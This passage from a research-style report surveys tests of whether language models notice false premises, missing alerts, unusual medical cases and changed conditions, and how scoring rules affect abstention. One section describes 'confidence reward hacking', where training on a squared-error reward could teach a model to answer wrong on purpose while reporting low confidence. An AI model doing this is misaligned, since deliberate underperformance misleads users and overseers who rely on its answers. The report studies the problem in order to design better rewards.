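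The multiple-choice format also helped the chatbots. In a one-day comparison, their average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71% when they had to answer without a list of options. A person in an emergency has no such list and may also be wrong about what has happened. To test the effect of such mistakes, Suzgun and colleagues changed one fact in each of a set of questions. One question, about an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, asked who the six survivors were and included an option that actually described the nine people who died. The table shows results for the four models they tested this way.

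| Model | Ordinary questions answered correctly | False-premise questions answered correctly | False premises noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 19% | 36% |

A resident who asks when she can go home "now that the order has been lifted" may be relying on a rumour. The last column matters most for her, because a chatbot that questions the premise gives her a reason to check, even if it can't find the current order. Each model was asked only 100 altered questions, all deliberately misleading, so the results don't show how often chatbots question false premises in ordinary use.

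Newer chatbots may do better, but these tests do not cover the strongest models of late 2026. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes an August 2026 test by NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard, in which popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. A story that foreign media have been spreading is probably easier to check than a warning issued ten minutes ago.

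### Weather alerts the model could not see

*False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) tested a chatbot on official warnings. Fadurudeen had been trying out his own emergency assistant in Tucson during a flash flood warning when a version without access to alerts said there were none, although there were two. To find out how common this error was, he recorded real US alerts over four days in October 2026 and replayed them to Claude Sonnet 4.6 under different conditions.

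The test included 69 cases with an active alert and 32 without one. An answer counted as false reassurance if it denied the alert or the hazard, for instance by saying there was no immediate threat. It counted as a false alarm if the model rated the danger above "none" when no alert was active.

| What the model received | False reassurance | False alarms | False alarms rated moderate or higher |
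|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts and the assistant's full instructions | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Alerts and simpler instructions | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| Simpler instructions, no alerts | 26 of 69 | 31 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| The same, plus an instruction to admit that it could not see alerts | 31 of 69 | 32 of 32 | 15 of 32 |

Access to the alerts eliminated false reassurance in this sample, but three requests in the first row failed and returned no advice. Telling the model to admit that it might not know about recent events did not help. It did so in only 12 of 69 answers, and 31 others still described calm conditions or no immediate threat. The increase from 26 such answers without the instruction could easily be chance, so the instruction may have had no effect.

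The model also needs instructions for when there are no alerts. One added sentence told it to say plainly that there were none and not to invent urgency, which reduced the false alarms in the second row from 28 to 10. The alert feed needs checking too. Ten tsunami warnings in an early version of the data were official test messages, which the assistant could have presented to users as real.

This was a small study of one model by the person who built the assistant, and he alone classified the answers. He finalized the categories after seeing some results. His recording computer was asleep for 77% of the four days, so he probably missed many short-lived warnings, and the sample had no alerts of the highest severity. The gap between 0 and 26 is too large to be due to chance, but the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

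### Why an unrecognised gap is more dangerous

If a chatbot has not heard of an evacuation order and does not recognise that it could have missed one, it may tell a resident that none exists. Better search helps it miss fewer orders, but no search finds everything, so the chatbot still has to recognise when its information may be incomplete or out of date. It also needs this ability to decide whether to search, as the Maduro case showed.

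Consider a resident who smells smoke and thinks there is a 20% chance that her street is under an evacuation order. She asks a chatbot that has no access to orders, and it says there are none. She assumes that it checked, that it would have found 95% of real orders and that it never invents one. On those assumptions, the chance of an order falls to

(0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80) ≈ 1.2%.

The real chance is still 20%, because the chatbot would have given the same answer either way. If the 2% threshold from the hurricane example also applies to her, the answer has changed her decision. If the chatbot had said it could not see evacuation orders, she would still think the chance was 20% and would know to check the county's website.

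Models can recognise missing evidence in some settings. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on claims about 737 news events, using evidence that ended three days before the event, on the day or three days after. With the earliest evidence, "ambiguous" was the correct answer for 84% of the claims, and the more capable models often gave it. But the test supplied the evidence and offered "ambiguous" as an option, while a chatbot advising a resident in an emergency has to raise the possibility of missing evidence unprompted.

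The same data show how quickly evidence arrives. Among claims that people eventually judged true or false, there was enough evidence to settle 24% three days before the event and 96% by the end of the day it made headlines. Many evacuations, however, are over by the end of that day.

### What a good answer contains

A useful answer about a warning includes who issued it, when they issued it, and when the chatbot last checked it. At 3:30 p.m. in Hawaii, a good answer would have been that the tsunami warning issued at 2:43 was still in force as of a minute ago, and that people in evacuation zones should leave immediately. It would have added that they should stay away until officials cancel the warning, because calm water before the waves are due isn't evidence of safety. A link to the warning center's page would let the reader confirm the answer quickly. Grok's false answer also included an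 authority and a time, so these details help only if the reader can check them or the software copies them directly from the official feed.

Fadurudeen recommends that an assistant distinguish "no alert found" from "alerts not checked". An assistant can give the same calm answer in both cases, but only the first is evidence of safety, and only for the area and time searched. An assistant that couldn't check should say so first and tell the person where to look. It can still give advice that doesn't depend on the missing information, such as to leave at once if flames are visible or if the ground has shaken hard near the coast.

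A chatbot should also require stronger evidence for a cancellation than for a warning. Evacuating because of an outdated warning usually takes a few hours, but a person who returns because of a false cancellation may be on the beach when the wave arrives. Repeated false alarms also do harm, although findings differ in the studies Fadurudeen cites on how much they discourage people from responding to later warnings. When a chatbot reports that a warning is over but the official page still shows it, people should follow the official page.

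## Tests of whether language models notice that a case does not fit

A language model can fail because it lacks a fact, as when a chatbot denies that a new evacuation order exists. It can also fail when the decisive fact is in its prompt, if the rest of the case looks so familiar that it gives the usual answer. Kahneman and Klein regarded noticing that a case doesn't fit the familiar pattern as a sign of real expertise. The most direct tests of this ability in language models come from medicine, because researchers can change one detail of a familiar case so that the usual answer becomes wrong.

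### Questions that invite the usual answer

People who have learned one way to solve a type of problem tend to keep using it when it no longer works, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA (medical abstraction and reasoning corpus), a test of 100 multiple-choice questions written to provoke this effect in language models.

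One question describes a patient who takes a blood thinner and has become less alert. Doctors would normally order a scan to look for bleeding in the brain. But this patient has no brain because of anencephaly, so a brain bleed is impossible. The correct answer is to gather more information, since the patient may always have been this drowsy.

Another question involves an unreliable blood pressure reading and an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 followed the usual routine of measuring again and suggested using a nonexistent forehead blood pressure cuff. GPT-4o failed a question whose correct answer was to try to wake a patient who seemed unconscious.

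Kim and colleagues wanted to test flexibility rather than knowledge, so they kept only questions that at least two of three physicians thought a medical graduate could reasonably answer. Five physicians took the test online within two hours and scored 66% on average. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, and o1 scored 48%.

The models were also overconfident. The researchers asked a model each question 15 times, changing only the patient's age by a few days, and measured its confidence by how much its answers agreed. A model can therefore look very confident while giving the same wrong answer every time. There were 20 questions that most of the physicians missed, and DeepSeek-R1 was consistently wrong on 8 of them.

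These scores are now out of date. Members of the same group tested newer models in January 2026 (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026, *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*). Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast also did about as well as the physicians. GPT-5.1 rejected the forehead reading and based treatment on the patient's condition. Newer models were generally better calibrated, though some overconfidence remained.

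With only five physicians tested, the average score for doctors could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 75%, so the test cannot show whether the best models are better than doctors. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed, Claude 4.1 Opus was consistently right on 11 and consistently wrong on 5. This comparison favours the model because the researchers selected those questions for the physicians' mistakes. It still shows that the model and the physicians often fail on different questions, which makes each more useful as a check on the other.

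Some of the improvement may have other causes. Kim and colleagues put the questions online, so newer models could have been trained on them. About half the questions also offer the option of seeking more information, and a model that tends to choose it could score higher for that reason alone. A stricter test would pair each of these questions with a nearly identical one in which waiting to learn more is the wrong choice.

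### Removing the right answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the answer options but not the patient descriptions. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard medical test, and replaced each correct option (in one question, "Reassurance") with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of the questions, and six models answered both versions of those 68.

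| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% | 9 |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 59% | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 49% | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% | 38 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would do equally well on both versions, because the medicine has not changed. Scores fell least for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason step by step. The researchers ran the test in March and April 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

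The argument also leaves out how much harder the altered questions are. A test taker can answer an ordinary question by seeing that one option is better than the rest, but to answer an altered one she has to be sure that every remaining option is wrong. Suppose three options are left and she recognises each wrong option 90% of the time. If her errors are independent, she rejects all three about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), although she might have answered nearly every original question correctly. Her score would then fall by more than DeepSeek-R1's, even if she did not rely on memorised patterns. No doctors took the test, so nobody knows how far their scores would have fallen.

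The test is still relevant to emergencies, where the right action may not be on a checklist or menu. But the patient in these questions is as familiar as before, so a model can fail without overlooking anything unusual about the case.

### Questions with no answer

In *Large language models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, Griot and colleagues (2025) describe MetaMedQA, a test to which they added medical questions that nobody could answer. Metacognition here means judging one's own knowledge. For example, if a question asks which of two drugs to give but leaves out the finding that would decide between them, the model should point out that the finding is missing. Kim and colleagues cite the study as evidence of a large mismatch between models' confidence and accuracy. The study appeared in early 2025, so it describes old models.

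*AbstentionBench* (2025), by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, tests models on unanswerable questions beyond medicine. It reports that models trained to reason fail on such questions, and that this training tended to make them worse at declining to answer.

This seems to conflict with the mARC-QA results, where stronger reasoning helped. But many mARC-QA questions list seeking more information as an option, so a model can earn a mark by choosing it. Reasoning can help a model see that a brain bleed is impossible, while training rewards still push it to answer questions that have no answer.

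### Textbook emergencies and less typical ones

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Over the next few days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 patient descriptions, two for each of 30 scenarios, one with measurements such as lab results and one without. They then varied the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether someone had played down or exaggerated the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to an emergency department immediately. Three physicians had set the correct levels, but no other doctors took the test for comparison.

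The main test contained two clear emergencies, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The researchers separately added four textbook emergencies. The table shows how often ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough.

| Emergency | Responses | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 128 | 0 |
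| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 |
| Asthma attack | 32 | 28 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues combined the last two rows into a headline failure rate of 52%, but 28 of the 33 errors came from a single scenario, so the figure is not a reliable estimate for emergencies in general. The contrast with the textbook cases is more informative. Stroke and anaphylaxis are emergencies as soon as someone recognises them, whereas the urgency of an asthma attack depends on how it is developing.

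In one version, a 36-year-old man is wheezing after using his rescue inhaler four times without relief, and his carbon dioxide is slightly raised. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast enough to lower their carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests that he is tiring. ChatGPT Health described the raised level as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but then wrote that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure" and pointed out that he could still speak in full sentences. Of its 16 responses to this version, 13 advised him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

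The model had therefore detected the warning sign but explained it away, as people did in some of the poor decisions that Klein reviewed. Reassurance from other people may make this more likely. In borderline cases, adding someone else's opinion of the symptoms increased the share of recommendations that changed, from 3% to 13%, and slightly more than half of all the changes were towards less urgent care.

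An irrelevant detail could also change the response. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis helpline banner in all 16 responses to a description of one suicidal patient, but in none of the 16 when the same description included normal lab results. A model has to distinguish changes that affect what the patient needs from those that don't.

### How the format changes the result

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that much of the reported failure came from how the test was set up. The test's prompt required the model to give its recommendation as a single letter, use only the information given and ask no questions. They gave the same 60 descriptions, without variations such as race and reassurance, to six models available in early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did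 not test ChatGPT Health.

The table shows their results for the four descriptions of asthma and ketoacidosis.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter | 17% |
| Patient's own words | One letter | 21% |
| Patient's own words | Free text | 50% |

With the original prompt, all eight errors came from the asthma case without measurements. The free-text figure was much worse, but every one of those errors was advice to get care the same day, which the graders counted as "within 24 to 48 hours" because the scale had no same-day category. In 60% of free-text answers, the model made its advice depend on something it asked the patient to check or report. A patient who can reply might get the right advice a minute later, but a test with one message cannot measure this.

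The format had the opposite effect on another asthma case, which language models had written under a physician's direction. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in only 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it answered in its own words. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 0 and 25. Two Claude models got the case right every time in both formats.

These results weaken the claim that such models miss half of all emergencies, but they do not show that free text is safer. Whether "see a doctor today" is good enough for a man struggling to breathe depends on how late in the day he asks and how fast he is getting worse. Doctors may disagree about this. A clinician reviewed 15 disputed answers, drawn from the whole set of cases, and agreed with the official level of urgency in six.

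Newer models still make some of these errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) reports a test on respiratory questions, with 50 responses per model to high-risk cases. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4 of the 50, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. In a separate score, ChatGPT recognised all the warning signs in 44 responses, Gemini in 39 and Grok in 34. These cases differ from those in the January test, so the lower error rates don't prove that models have improved.

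### Scoring that rewards a guess

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions with four options each. Both can answer 70 of the questions correctly and can only guess at the other 30. One answers "I don't know" to those 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets an average of 7.5 of them right, and so scores 77.5 on average. The second model ranks higher, although its 22 or so wrong answers look just like its right ones.

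The same problem arises in training. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers usually reward models only for correct answers when training them to reason, which can encourage guessing. This may help explain the AbstentionBench result.

They build on a rule from Kalai and colleagues that makes guessing costly. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. If the chance of being right is p, answering has a positive expected score when

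p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) > 0, which simplifies to p > t.

If t is 75%, each wrong answer subtracts 3 points. The model that guessed would then score 77.5 − 22.5 × 3 = 10, while the one that abstained would still score 70.

The right penalty for abstaining depends on who can take over. Abstaining may do no harm if a specialist is on the line, but it is harmful if nobody else can help in time. Suppose abstaining loses 1 point and a wrong answer still loses 3. Answering is then worthwhile whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. A model that has learned one fixed threshold could therefore answer too readily in a hospital and abstain too often when the user is alone with a collapsed relative.

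### Whether models act on their own confidence

A penalty for wrong answers can help only if a model can tell to some extent when it is likely to be wrong and acts on that. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 factual questions, such as who won a particular award in 2010. Models first had to choose one of four answers. The researchers measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave its chosen answer, corrected for general overconfidence. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, declining to answer.

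The less confident a model had been the first time, the more likely it was to decline, with no sharp cutoff. Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small model from Google, declined half the time when its confidence was about 38%. GPT-4o did so at about 77%. GPT-4o's confidence also predicted its choice much better than the difficulty of the question did.

To show that confidence caused the behaviour, Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's confidence directly. They measured how the model's internal activity differed between questions where it was confident and questions where it was not, then added or subtracted that difference while it worked on 500 other questions. Gemma declined about 28% of the questions without any intervention, 66.5% when they lowered its confidence as far as they could, and 7% when they raised it. The accuracy of the answers it gave changed much less, from 59% to 54%, so the intervention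 mainly affected how often it answered.

Acting on confidence did not make the models good at choosing what to decline, as the results per 1,000 questions show.

| Model | Option to decline | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 637 | 363 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 300 | 134 | 566 |
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 551 | 449 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | 416 | 312 | 272 |

GPT-4o gave 229 fewer wrong answers but also 337 fewer right ones. If it had declined the same number of questions at random, it would have given about 276 right answers and 158 wrong ones, which is only slightly worse. The prompt may have contributed, because it warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one, and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

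Users also cannot set the threshold precisely by asking. When the researchers told GPT-4o to answer only above a stated level of confidence, it was more cautious than instructed. When its measured confidence was 80%, it declined to answer half the time even at a stated threshold of about 46%. Gemma largely ignored the same instruction until the researchers reworded it. An emergency service that relies on such an instruction would have to test it with the exact model and wording it uses.

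In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that wording matters, using newer models than GPT-4o and Gemma 3. They asked factual questions about little-known subjects. Each time the model answered "I don't know", they made it give its best guess to see whether it had held back a right or wrong answer. The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini.

| Instructions | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Wrong answers held back | Right answers given |
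|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about abstaining | 97% | 53% | 5% | 99% |
| Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% |

The simple instruction produced the lowest error rate, but only because the model withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. I-CALM combines a request for a confidence rating, some principles about honesty and an announced score of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". With those scores, answering makes sense above 70% confidence. Under I-CALM, GPT-5 mini withheld fewer of its wrong answers than under the simple instruction, but it kept most of its right ones. Ranking its answers by stated confidence and keeping the top 56% worked slightly better than I-CALM, with 32% wrong. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a small Llama model, I-CALM did better than that ranking.

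### Training models to state honest confidence

Developers can also train a model to report its confidence accurately, but a careless reward can backfire. A common penalty is the Brier score, the same squared error that Wessel and colleagues used for heat forecasts. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering correctly and says so. Its average penalty is

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states almost zero confidence receives almost no penalty under this score. Training on the score alone could therefore teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose and accurately report low confidence in them. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and their experiments show that it can arise on realistic sets of questions.

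Adding 1 point for a correct answer solves the problem. The honest attempt then earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average, while the deliberate failure earns about zero. Tan and colleagues worked out in general which rewards make a model do best by trying its hardest and reporting its true confidence. Some of these rewards tend to produce overconfidence and others underconfidence, so developers can choose which way a model should err. For an emergency adviser, underconfidence is safer if another source of advice is available.

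The researchers trained and tested models on mathematics and on questions about supplied texts. In one version they removed two of the texts at random, so a model sometimes had to answer without the relevant evidence. Such a test is more like an emergency than an ordinary exam is. But training can only teach a model how often it is right on the kinds of question used, and a new kind of emergency may not resemble any of them.

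### Separating difficulty, oversight and novelty

A model that does worse on altered questions may have missed the change, or it may have noticed it and found the new question harder. Comparing models with people on both the ordinary and altered versions would help separate these explanations. If DeepSeek-R1 loses 9 points on the altered questions and doctors also lose 9, the altered questions are probably just harder. If the doctors lose only 2, the other 7 points need a different explanation. Bedi and colleagues tested models on both versions but had no human participants, while Kim and colleagues included physicians but had no ordinary versions of their questions.

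Another useful test would be to ask the altered question twice, adding a note the second time that points out the decisive detail. A model that fails without the note but succeeds with it had the necessary knowledge but did not use the detail unprompted. A model that fails both times either lacks the knowledge or cannot apply it.

Reading a model's written reasoning can help show how it failed. *MedEinst* (2026) describes tests in which one piece of evidence should change the diagnosis, and sorts the failures of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and QwQ-32B by how the model handled that evidence. Sometimes the model never mentioned it, and sometimes it mentioned the evidence but still chose the most likely diagnosis without trying to rule that diagnosis out. More advanced models such as GPT-5 also invented explanations to make the evidence fit the wrong diagnosis, much as ChatGPT Health did with the raised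 carbon dioxide. These failures need different remedies, since a checklist of findings could help a model that overlooks evidence but not one that explains it away. However, a model's written reasoning may leave out what determined its answer.

These results do not show that a model with low confidence has recognised a new situation. Kumaran et al. and Zong et al. used only questions that had answers, and a model can be unsure who won an obscure award even when nothing unusual has happened. A model can also recognise that a case is unusual and be rightly certain what to do. The table shows how to combine the judgment of whether a case is unusual with the judgment of how certain to be about what to do.

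| Type of case | Example | Confidence in the right answer | Flag as unusual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and easy | A textbook stroke | High | No |
| Familiar and hard | Early sepsis with vague symptoms | Low | No |
| Unusual but easy once noticed | A suspected brain bleed in a patient with no brain | High | Yes |
| Unusual and hard | A feverish patient with an unknown disease | Low | Yes |

A test of novelty detection must include all four types and collect the two judgments separately. Otherwise, a model that flags every hard case could look good at recognising new ones. The difference between hard and new cases also matters in practice, because a hospital that sends only low-confidence answers to a doctor would catch many of the hard cases but miss a confident recommendation of a brain scan for the patient with no brain.

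## How to test whether a model detects novelty in a crisis

Before large language models came into wide use, the US military's research agency, DARPA, tried to measure how well AI agents cope with novelty. DARPA (2019) announced the programme, Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), noting that AI systems had mastered Go and chess, which have rigid rules, but adapted poorly to the changing conditions that troops face. SAIL-ON's evaluators therefore changed a task partway through and measured whether an agent noticed and recovered. Parts of this method can also test an AI emergency adviser.

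### Changing a game partway through

The programme's researchers defined novelty as anything that violates an assumption, stated or unstated, in an agent's model of the world. According to *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023), some teams built the test worlds and invented the changes, while others built agents to detect and handle them. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) explains that the two kinds of team worked largely independently, so developers could not prepare an agent for a particular change.

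A working group sorted novelties into eight levels. In *NovPhy*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) created one example of each in a version of Angry Birds, a game where players use a slingshot to fire birds at pigs. The last column of the table adds a possible equivalent in an emergency.

| Level | Change in the game | Possible equivalent in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | A pig or block has a new colour | A garage contains an unfamiliar type of battery |
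| Agents | A fan blows objects sideways | Volunteers start directing traffic |
| Actions | An existing updraught becomes stronger | A dam operator releases twice the usual flow |
| Interactions | Round wooden objects become magnetic | A stored chemical reacts with firefighting foam |
| Relations | The slingshot moves to the other side | The only open exit is at the back of the building |
| Environments | Gravity reverses | The whole district loses its phone network |
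| Goals | The updraught pushes down instead of up | The dam operator starts protecting a different town |
| Events | A storm follows the first shot | An explosion weakens a wall that falls later |

*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) maps categories of novelty onto military scenarios, where an opponent can change the situation on purpose. An opponent will look for changes the agent misses, so a good average score on randomly chosen changes may overstate how well the agent would do in a war.

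### What the trials measure

In a SAIL-ON trial, an agent works through a series of ordinary tasks until the evaluators introduce one change, which lasts for the rest of the trial. The agent doesn't know when the change will come. A trial counts as correctly detected if the agent raises no flag before the change and at least one after it. The detection delay is the number of changed tasks up to and including the first correct flag, so the best possible delay is 1. Evaluators also compare the agent's success before and after the change. In some runs they tell the agent when the change happens, to see how well it copes without having to notice the change itself.

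Correct detection combines hits and false alarms in one number, so the same agent can look much worse in a longer trial. An agent with a 2% chance of a false alarm on each ordinary task has a 92% chance of getting through four such tasks without one, but only a 45% chance of getting through 40.

The average delay can also mislead, because it covers only the trials the agent got right. The Angry Birds program with the shortest delay, Pig Shooter, took about five tasks to notice a change but detected only about 15% of changes. Another program, Datalab, took about eight tasks and detected 45%. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026), which covers alarms for faulty sensors, avoids this problem by also assigning a delay to each fault the alarm misses. The changed part of each Angry Birds trial lasted 40 tasks. If every trial without a correct detection counted as a 40-task delay, the average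 would be about 35 tasks for Pig Shooter and 26 for Datalab.

### Results from Monopoly and Angry Birds

Monopoly was one of the programme's main test worlds. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that played trials of 100 games against three standard opponents. It won 76% of games before any change. The table shows its results for different kinds of change, which the evaluators had graded as easy, medium or hard.

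| Change | Correctly detected (easy / medium / hard) | Games won afterwards (easy / medium / hard) |
|---|---|---|
| New classes of objects or actions | 40% / 47% / 48% | 71% / 65% / 29% |
| New values, such as different rents | 90% / 90% / 75% | 70% / 94% / 62% |
| New arrangement of the board or colour sets | 52% / 32% / 32% | 75% / 78% / 82% |

A higher detection rate often did not mean better recovery. The agent correctly detected only 32% of the hard rearrangements but still won 82% of the games that followed, probably because it read many current values straight from the board and some changes barely affected its strategy. It detected nearly half of the hard new classes but won only 29% of the games after them, so a test that measured only detection would have ranked the two results in the wrong order.

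An agent in a later evaluation did much better. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023) reports more than 60 changes to actions, interactions and relations. The agent detected 100% of them in eight of the nine combinations of type and difficulty and 80% in the ninth, with no false alarms.

This agent carried an explicit list of Monopoly's rules and compared each new state of the board with the one it expected. For example, a player with $500 who pays the $50 fine to leave jail should have $450. If the player has $477 instead, something has changed, so the agent tries every possible fine and keeps the one that fits, which is $23. This works because a program can hold every rule of the game, but nobody can write such a list for a flooded town. An emergency adviser therefore has to notice when events depart from much less exact expectations.

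In Angry Birds, the 47 human participants correctly detected 96% of changes, with an average delay of 1.07 tasks, while the best program, Datalab, detected 45%. The comparison favours people somewhat, because their trials had at most four ordinary tasks in which to raise a false alarm, while the programs' trials had up to 40. People also had to say after every task whether they had noticed anything new, which reminded them to look.

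The programs flagged a change when their success rate shifted, so they usually had to fail several times first. Those failures are acceptable in a game but not in an evacuation. The captain in the hot, quiet house ordered his men out before the floor gave way. A test for emergencies therefore has to reward a model for detecting evidence that its advice is about to fail, rather than that it has already failed.

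*Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* (Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues, 2024) argues that a fully developed system should go beyond recovery and be "antifragile". Such a system adapts quickly to a harmful surprise and gets better at handling others, as an immune system does. Evaluators could test this by presenting a related surprise later and checking whether the system handles it faster.

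### Language models under changed conditions

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, built a similar test for language models that carry out computer tasks by typing commands. They took tasks that a model had already solved, found an assumption behind each solution and made it false. For example, if a solution saved a file in a certain folder, they might make that folder read-only. They kept a changed task only if the old solution failed and a revised one worked.

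On one set of 140 pairs, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84% on the original tasks to 53% on the changed ones. GPT-5.5 fell from 97% to 75%. Success on the original tasks was a poor predictor of success on the changed ones. GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks (95% to 89%) but lower on the changed ones (62% to 74%).

The models often detected the change but did not adapt to it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both detected it in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 then revised its strategy in 78% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47%. Weaker models more often retried what had just failed.

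Singh and colleagues also ran a version that told the model exactly what had changed. They calculate the share of the lost performance that this restores as

(success when told − success when not told) / (success on the original task − success when not told).

If a model succeeds at 90% of original tasks, 60% of changed tasks, and 80% of changed tasks when told about the change, then telling it recovers 20 of the 30 percentage points lost, or 67%. The actual average was 72%, so most of the loss came from having to discover and diagnose the change, and the rest from having to work around it.

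GPT-5.5's scores may be inflated, because it helped build the pairs and they include only changed tasks that it had solved at least once. The test also has no surprising but irrelevant changes, so a model would lose no points for treating every oddity as important.

In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a model reads several measurements, only some of which matter, and picks one of four responses, ranging from weakest to strongest. It has to work out the rule for choosing by trying cases of its own. Partway through, the rule changes without warning. One relevant measurement stops mattering and another takes its place, while the effect of a third reverses.

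On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect choices score 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67 and GPT-6 Sol scored 62. On a separate measure of how well they identified what had changed, Gemini scored 64 and GPT-6 Sol scored 48. Across the models, in 36% of eligible runs, the model's final description of the rule was exactly the same as before the change. Performance dropped as soon as the rule changed, and no model fully recovered.

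Reversals were the hardest change for the models to identify. In 18% of runs, they identified the replaced measurements but missed the reversal, while the opposite happened in only 4%. This weakness is worrying in an emergency adviser because reversals are the more dangerous kind of distribution shift. Models that rechecked cases they had tried before the change tended to identify it better. Forcing models to try more cases did not improve their decisions, as they needed to choose more informative ones.

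Both tests let a model try something, see it fail and try again with little penalty, whereas an adviser in an emergency may get only one attempt.

### Scenarios that differ by one fact

Evaluators can write three versions of a test case that are identical except for one message from a bridge inspector. In all three, a county duty officer asks a model how to evacuate 40 care home residents as a river rises. The county's plan is to send full-size buses over the River Road bridge. A hill road is also open but takes 40 minutes longer.

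| Version | Inspector's message | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A crew repainted the railings grey last week | Use the bridge |
| Decisive | The flood has washed away the ground under one pier | Keep the buses off the bridge |
| Odd but irrelevant | A film crew painted the railings bright pink last week | Use the bridge |

A model that raises the alarm at anything odd will pass the decisive version and fail the one with pink railings. A model that always follows the plan will do the opposite. Evaluators should therefore give credit for a set only if the model handles all three versions correctly.

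In some sets, the decisive fact should sound routine. Otherwise, a model could succeed by reacting to alarming words such as "flood" and "washed away". For example, the inspector might mention a new weight limit of 7.5 tonnes, which rules out a full-size bus, while the irrelevant message describes a dramatic crash on the bridge that crews cleared an hour ago without finding any damage.

The test also needs cases that are difficult but familiar. For example, two river forecasts might disagree about when the water will peak, as happens in many floods. The model's answer should express uncertainty about the timing but not flag the situation as unusual. As in the medical question tests, evaluators have to record these two judgments separately.

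The prompt should not hint at what the test is for. A question such as "Is anything unusual here?" tells the model to look for something unusual, and a busy officer may not think to ask it. The evaluators should start a new conversation for each version so that the model can't compare them. Afterwards, they can repeat the decisive version with an explicit warning about the pier, as Singh and colleagues did with their changes. Emergency staff should take the same test for comparison.

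### Adding a clock

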